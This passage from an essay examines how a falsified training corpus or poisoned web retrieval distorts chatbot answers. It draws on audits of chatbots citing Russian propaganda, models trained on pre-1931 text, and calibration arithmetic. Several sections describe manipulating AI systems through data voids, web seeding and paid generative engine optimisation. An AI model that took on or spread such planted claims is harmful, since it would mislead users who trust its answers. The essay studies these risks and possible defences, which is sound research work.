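It also counts against the idea that falsehood as such corrupts a model. The documents about well-behaved AI were invented, and some were written as news reports or research papers, yet the models trained on them became better aligned. What seems to have mattered was how the AI systems in those documents behaved. None of these studies made the comparison needed to find out whether false history affects values too. Researchers would need to pretrain one model on an accurate history and another on a forged one, give them the same post-training, and compare their honesty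 on unrelated subjects.

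## Whether outside evidence or admitted uncertainty can repair the answers

A model trained on a forged history doesn't have to answer from memory. Many chatbots can search the web before they reply, a step called retrieval. The system turns the user's question into a search query and copies text from the results into the model's prompt, and the model bases its answer on that text. If a foreign insurer has published its records of the epidemic since the model was trained, the model could find them and stop giving the official toll of 5,000.

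Retrieval can therefore supply evidence that distinguishes the two worlds, as long as the adversary doesn't control what is retrieved. It also avoids the risk of fine-tuning a model to assert something it disbelieves, because the model can report a document's contents and who wrote it.

Retrieval can fail in two ways. The forger can publish web pages too, so the search may return more of his articles. Even if the search returns good evidence, the model has to judge it using what it learned from the distorted corpus.

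Suppose that after training, a model assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the low toll. It then finds independent foreign reports of a much higher one, each from a source that is right 70 per cent of the time. As in the example of the fifteen articles, each report multiplies the odds for the low toll by 3/7. One report lowers the probability to about 98 per cent, three lower it to 89 per cent, and six are needed to bring it below 50 per cent. If being trained on state press articles has also led the model to treat foreign papers as right only half the time about this country, each report multiplies the odds by one, and no number of them will change the answer.

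### Four audits of chatbots

Four teams have measured how often propaganda reaches chatbots' answers, using very different questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), the small study from Manchester and Bern, used claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) deliberately covered data voids, subjects with so few reliable sources that a search returns mostly unreliable ones. *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, tested claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, studied answers about that year's Latvian parliamentary election.

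| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, 10 of them on obscure claims | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Global Disinformation Index | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 128 from each of two models | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, with or without a caveat |
| Miller and colleagues | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation, in three languages | 3,000 from five models | 16.6% served the organisation's purpose; 30.9% discussed the subject without flagging the source; 52% rejected or debunked the claim |
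| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election, in three languages | 18,263 from four assistants | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |

The percentages measure different things, so a reader can't rank or average them. An answer that quotes a Russian ministry and then casts doubt on the claim counts as a repetition in the second row but wouldn't count as support in the first. The last row counts citations, whether or not the answer was wrong.

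Alyukov and colleagues tested a claim by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers, and suggested that Russia was seeding the web to influence chatbots. The researchers reasoned that if the seeding had worked, chatbots would cite Pravda sites in response to all kinds of prompts. Instead, 14 of the 34 citations came from NewsGuard's own very specific prompts and the other 20 from prompts the team had matched to stories found only on Pravda sites. They concluded that data voids were the more likely cause.

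But a sensible propagandist would target those subjects because he has little competition there. The same answer can therefore result from both a data void, where good pages are missing, and seeding, where someone has supplied bad ones. In the epidemic case, the censors create the void and the state press fills it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void on purpose. Their sample had only three prompts on widely debunked claims, and nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The study is decent evidence that four chatbots rarely endorsed these claims in April 2025, but weaker evidence about why they sometimes did.

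The Global Disinformation Index sought out the worst case, so its 70 per cent figure is a poor guide to ordinary questions. The severity also depends on how the models repeated the claims. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large did so in 48 per cent. That is roughly a fifth of all Claude's answers on these claims and a third of Mistral's.

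One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it could find came from Russian state media citing that ministry. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. A user who asks only once won't know which kind of answer they have received.

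The Demos claims were much less plausible. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries, founded the organisation behind them, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. The foundation claimed, among other things, that Ukraine put the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that GPT-4.1 Mini cited a foundation article as evidence for this. The experiments on planted facts had suggested that general knowledge protects models from absurd claims, but here it evidently wasn't enough. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model and had offered it only to developers, so ChatGPT might not have answered the same way.

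The Latvian study is the largest, and its results fit neither side of the dispute about voids and seeding well. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, but a data void should produce them on neglected ones. The covert Pravda network supplied only 1 per cent of the hostile citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and they didn't increase as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore mostly blame the way the assistants choose sources. When they asked in Russian about the 2026 Swedish election, 20.9 per cent of answers cited hostile-state sources, so Latvia's own Russian-language media can't be the whole explanation.

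The answers in the Latvian study were generally factual. A user who gets the date of an election from a Russian news agency, for example, gets the right date. But the assistants rarely identified such agencies as state-affiliated, so the user might later trust the same agency on a subject where it has a reason to lie.

### How many people are affected?

The rates also vary with the definition of a bad source. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots questions in five European languages about the war in Ukraine, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from an American think tank, reports that major AI platforms cite propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. The memo counts propaganda "aligned with the interests of U.S. adversaries", a broader category than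 sources attributed to one state.

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* uses surveys and Google search data to estimate how many chatbot replies in the European Union concern Ukraine, then multiplies that number by ISD's rate of 18 per cent. The result is at least 504,060 Russian-influenced answers a month. The project calls this estimate conservative, partly because it assumes that each person who uses a chatbot for news does so only once a month.

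That rate could still be too high. ISD wrote its own questions, and the ones biased in Russia's favour were more likely to get answers that cited Russian sources. If real users ask fewer loaded questions, their rate will be lower. The Latvian results also show that an answer can cite a Russian source without saying anything false.

Filling search results with a chosen message is also a legal business. Generative engine optimisation means writing and arranging web pages so that AI systems retrieve and cite them. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes tools sold openly on Chinese shopping sites for about $520 to $4,765 per quarter. One provider guarantees a top-three placement on any AI platform. If that guarantee is even roughly accurate, a government can fill a data void for very little money.

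### Bad searches and bad memories

A wrong answer from a chatbot with web search may come from the pages it found or from its training. A developer can block a website within minutes, but removing what a model has learned from it is harder.

The date of a false claim sometimes shows whether an AI tool got it from training or from retrieval. On 20 October 2026, someone posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations less than two weeks later, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. Their models had almost certainly finished training before the video existed, so the tools must have retrieved the claims.

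The cause is less clear in the Demos study, because the foundation has existed since 2021 and its articles could have been in the models' training data. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) attributes the results to poisoned retrieval and reports that the answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, on sites that made one source look like many. Those links are good evidence that searches found the material, but they don't show that the models would have answered differently without it. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post about the report, raises this objection.

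The same post disputes the evidence that the foundation designed its pages for AI systems. Miller says that 98 per cent of the pages his team examined gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. According to the post, a standard plugin for WordPress, a common publishing program, adds this setting automatically, and Demos's own website has it too. If so, the setting is not evidence of the foundation's intentions, but the answers still contain false claims.

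The Global Disinformation Index tried removing bad sources from the search by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. It compared 34 pairs of answers with and without the list. Material from those sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Other sites may also have repeated the claims, or the questions themselves may have suggested them.

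A developer could separate these causes by asking each question without search, then with ordinary search, then with documents that someone has checked. If the model gives the false death toll without search, it learned it in training. If it gives the false toll only with ordinary search, the error came from the pages it found. If it still gives the false toll when given accurate documents, it is misjudging them.

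### Models that know nothing after 1930

Researchers can also use language models trained only on old text to test whether new evidence can overcome a limited corpus. They know roughly what text such a model was trained on, and they can give it evidence that the writers of that text never saw.

*Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes Talkie, the largest of the three best-known language models trained on historical text. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text, mostly books, published between 1700 and 1913. GPT-1900, the smallest, learned from 22 billion tokens written before 1900. Luo's team gave all three models, and a small modern one, multiple-choice questions from school science. Most of the questions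 have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The modern wording of the questions may explain some of the gap. Even so, on the harder questions GPT-1900 does no better than guessing, and TypewriterLM does only slightly better. If either model failed to revise a belief when shown new evidence, it might just be too weak to follow the argument.

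TypewriterLM shows how closely a model's predictions follow its corpus. Luo and colleagues gave it descriptions of historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how probable the model rated each description. Its ratings fell for events after 1913, whereas a modern Llama model's stayed fairly flat. They haven't tested whether giving TypewriterLM information about those later events would change its predictions.

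In a test that comes closer to retrieval, Talkie's developers show a model trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and ask it to write new ones. Everything the model knows about Python has to come from the prompt. But its corpus contains nothing that contradicts the examples, so even a perfect score would only show that a model can learn about a subject its corpus left out, whereas accepting the true death toll would also require it to give up a false one.

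GPT-1900 is the only one of the three whose developer worked on a direct conflict between evidence and corpus. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes problems based on observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The developer used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reasoning well about why its old physics failed. Its best score was 0.58, after 385 training steps, on a scale that the card doesn't define, and a later version did better.

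This is weak evidence that a model can escape its corpus unaided. Whoever designed the rewards knew twentieth-century physics, so they gave the model guidance that a developer fooled by the false death toll couldn't give. The model may also have read some of the answers. According to the card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, an earlier stage of the same model, its extra physics texts ran up to 1905. By then Max Planck had published his quantum explanation of the radiation from hot objects, one of the phenomena in the test.

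Leaks like this are hard to prevent. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie can name the American president of 1936, although its corpus is supposed to stop in 1930. Its developers also used Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, which could have passed on modern knowledge. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that any comparison has a further problem, because no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date and not also in size and training method.

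These corpora are also outdated rather than deliberately misleading. Physicists in the 1890s weren't trying to hide the photoelectric effect, and some of them published careful measurements of it. A censor would have destroyed the measurements and imprisoned the physicists. Even a model that could work out modern physics from old texts written in good faith might fail to find a true death toll in a corpus falsified to hide it.

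GPT-1900's developer deliberately excluded strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments" from the conversations used to turn the model into an assistant, according to the card for the earlier stage. So the developer wanted the model to keep its old physics, at least until the contradiction training, but not to voice its old morals. That seems reasonable for a physics experiment, but it means that nobody can use this version to find out how a Victorian corpus, left alone, would shape an assistant's values.

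### Confidence learned from a false record

If a model can't find the truth, it might at least say how uncertain it is. But Talkie didn't when Willison asked it for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a computer format invented decades after Talkie's corpus ends. Instead of saying that it didn't know what an SVG was, it replied that someone had generated one in 1860 and described the pelican's posture on the saddle.

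A distorted corpus causes a harder problem, because a model can be confidently wrong without making anything up. Suppose it has read many claims that governments with control over their press have made about disasters. The rest of the corpus confirms 90 per cent of these claims, mostly because the same governments wrote it, but only 20 per cent are true. A model that has learned the corpus well will assign a typical claim a 90 per cent probability of being true, which is calibrated to the corpus but far too high.

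The usual check for calibration could make this worse. A common way to score a stated probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If a model says p about every claim and a share f of them are true, its average score is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p².

A developer whose answer key comes from the corpus will use f = 0.9, when the real value is 0.2:

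| Confidence the model states | Score against the corpus | Score against the world |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.16 |

The corpus-based score puts the three rows in exactly the wrong order. A developer who trained the model to improve it would be training out justified doubt. Checking twenty claims against burial records or other independent evidence would expose the mistake, since only about four would prove true instead of the expected eighteen. A small trusted sample is therefore useful here too, but it has to consist of claims of the same kind, because a model's calibration on chemistry questions doesn't measure how much it overrates official death tolls.

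Abstention, or declining to answer, has the same weakness if the model decides when to abstain based on its own confidence. Suppose a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, so that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −3 and abstaining 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. A model that is 90 per cent confident will therefore answer, but if its real chance of being right is 20 per cent, its average score will be 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2.

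### When a warning is useful

A model can have good reason to doubt an official claim even when it can't determine the truth. In its answer about Volnoye, Claude couldn't determine who held the village, but it could tell the user that only one side had reported on it.

Such suspicion also depends on evidence. A government that had also falsified the record of its censorship would look like one with a free press. But it would have to fool foreign journalists and exiles as well as its own citizens, and widespread censorship is harder to hide than one death toll. A forgery is therefore more likely to conceal the death toll than to remove general suspicion.

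Warnings help only if they are selective. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 50 of them on distorted subjects. If every answer carries the same notice that AI can make mistakes, the chance that a given answer is on a distorted subject is still 5 per cent. A better system might flag 80 per cent of the answers on distorted subjects and 10 per cent of the others. It would issue 135 warnings, 40 of them correct, so the chance would be about 30 per cent for an answer with a warning and about 1 per cent for an answer without one.

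The audits suggest that current systems flag such subjects unevenly. Among answers that repeated a contested claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 per cent and Mistral in 20 per cent. In the 2025 study, 30 answers cited a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim, and only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation. Two thirds of the answers citing Pravda sites gave some other caution, such as calling the claim unverified. The remaining third presented the sites as one side of conflicting reports, which made a propaganda outlet look like a normal participant in a debate.

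These figures concern caveats about claims found by search. They don't show whether a model answering from memory would notice that a subject was likely to be distorted, or whether its stated confidence would fall by the right amount. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could detect data voids and pass a warning to the chatbot. That would help when there are few good pages, but it might miss a subject like the epidemic, where a search would find hundreds of articles that all look good.

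Even a justified warning can leave the user unable to decide. The health minister still has to choose between halving the epidemic's deaths by vaccination and saving 10,000 people with clean water. To choose, she needs to know how likely it is that the official toll is wrong, not just that it may be unreliable. If the toll was either 5,000 or 50,000, vaccination saves more people on average once the chance of the higher toll exceeds one third. At the 30 per cent suspicion from the two-worlds example, vaccination would save 9,250 people on average, so clean water is still slightly better.

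She can also use the probability to work out how much it would help to learn the true toll before spending the money. If she could, she would choose clean water in the 70 per cent of cases where the toll was low and vaccination in the 30 per cent where it was high. That would save 14,500 people on average, 4,500 more than acting on the suspicion alone. An adviser that told her this and suggested sending someone to count graves before winter would have been useful even if it didn't know how many people had died.
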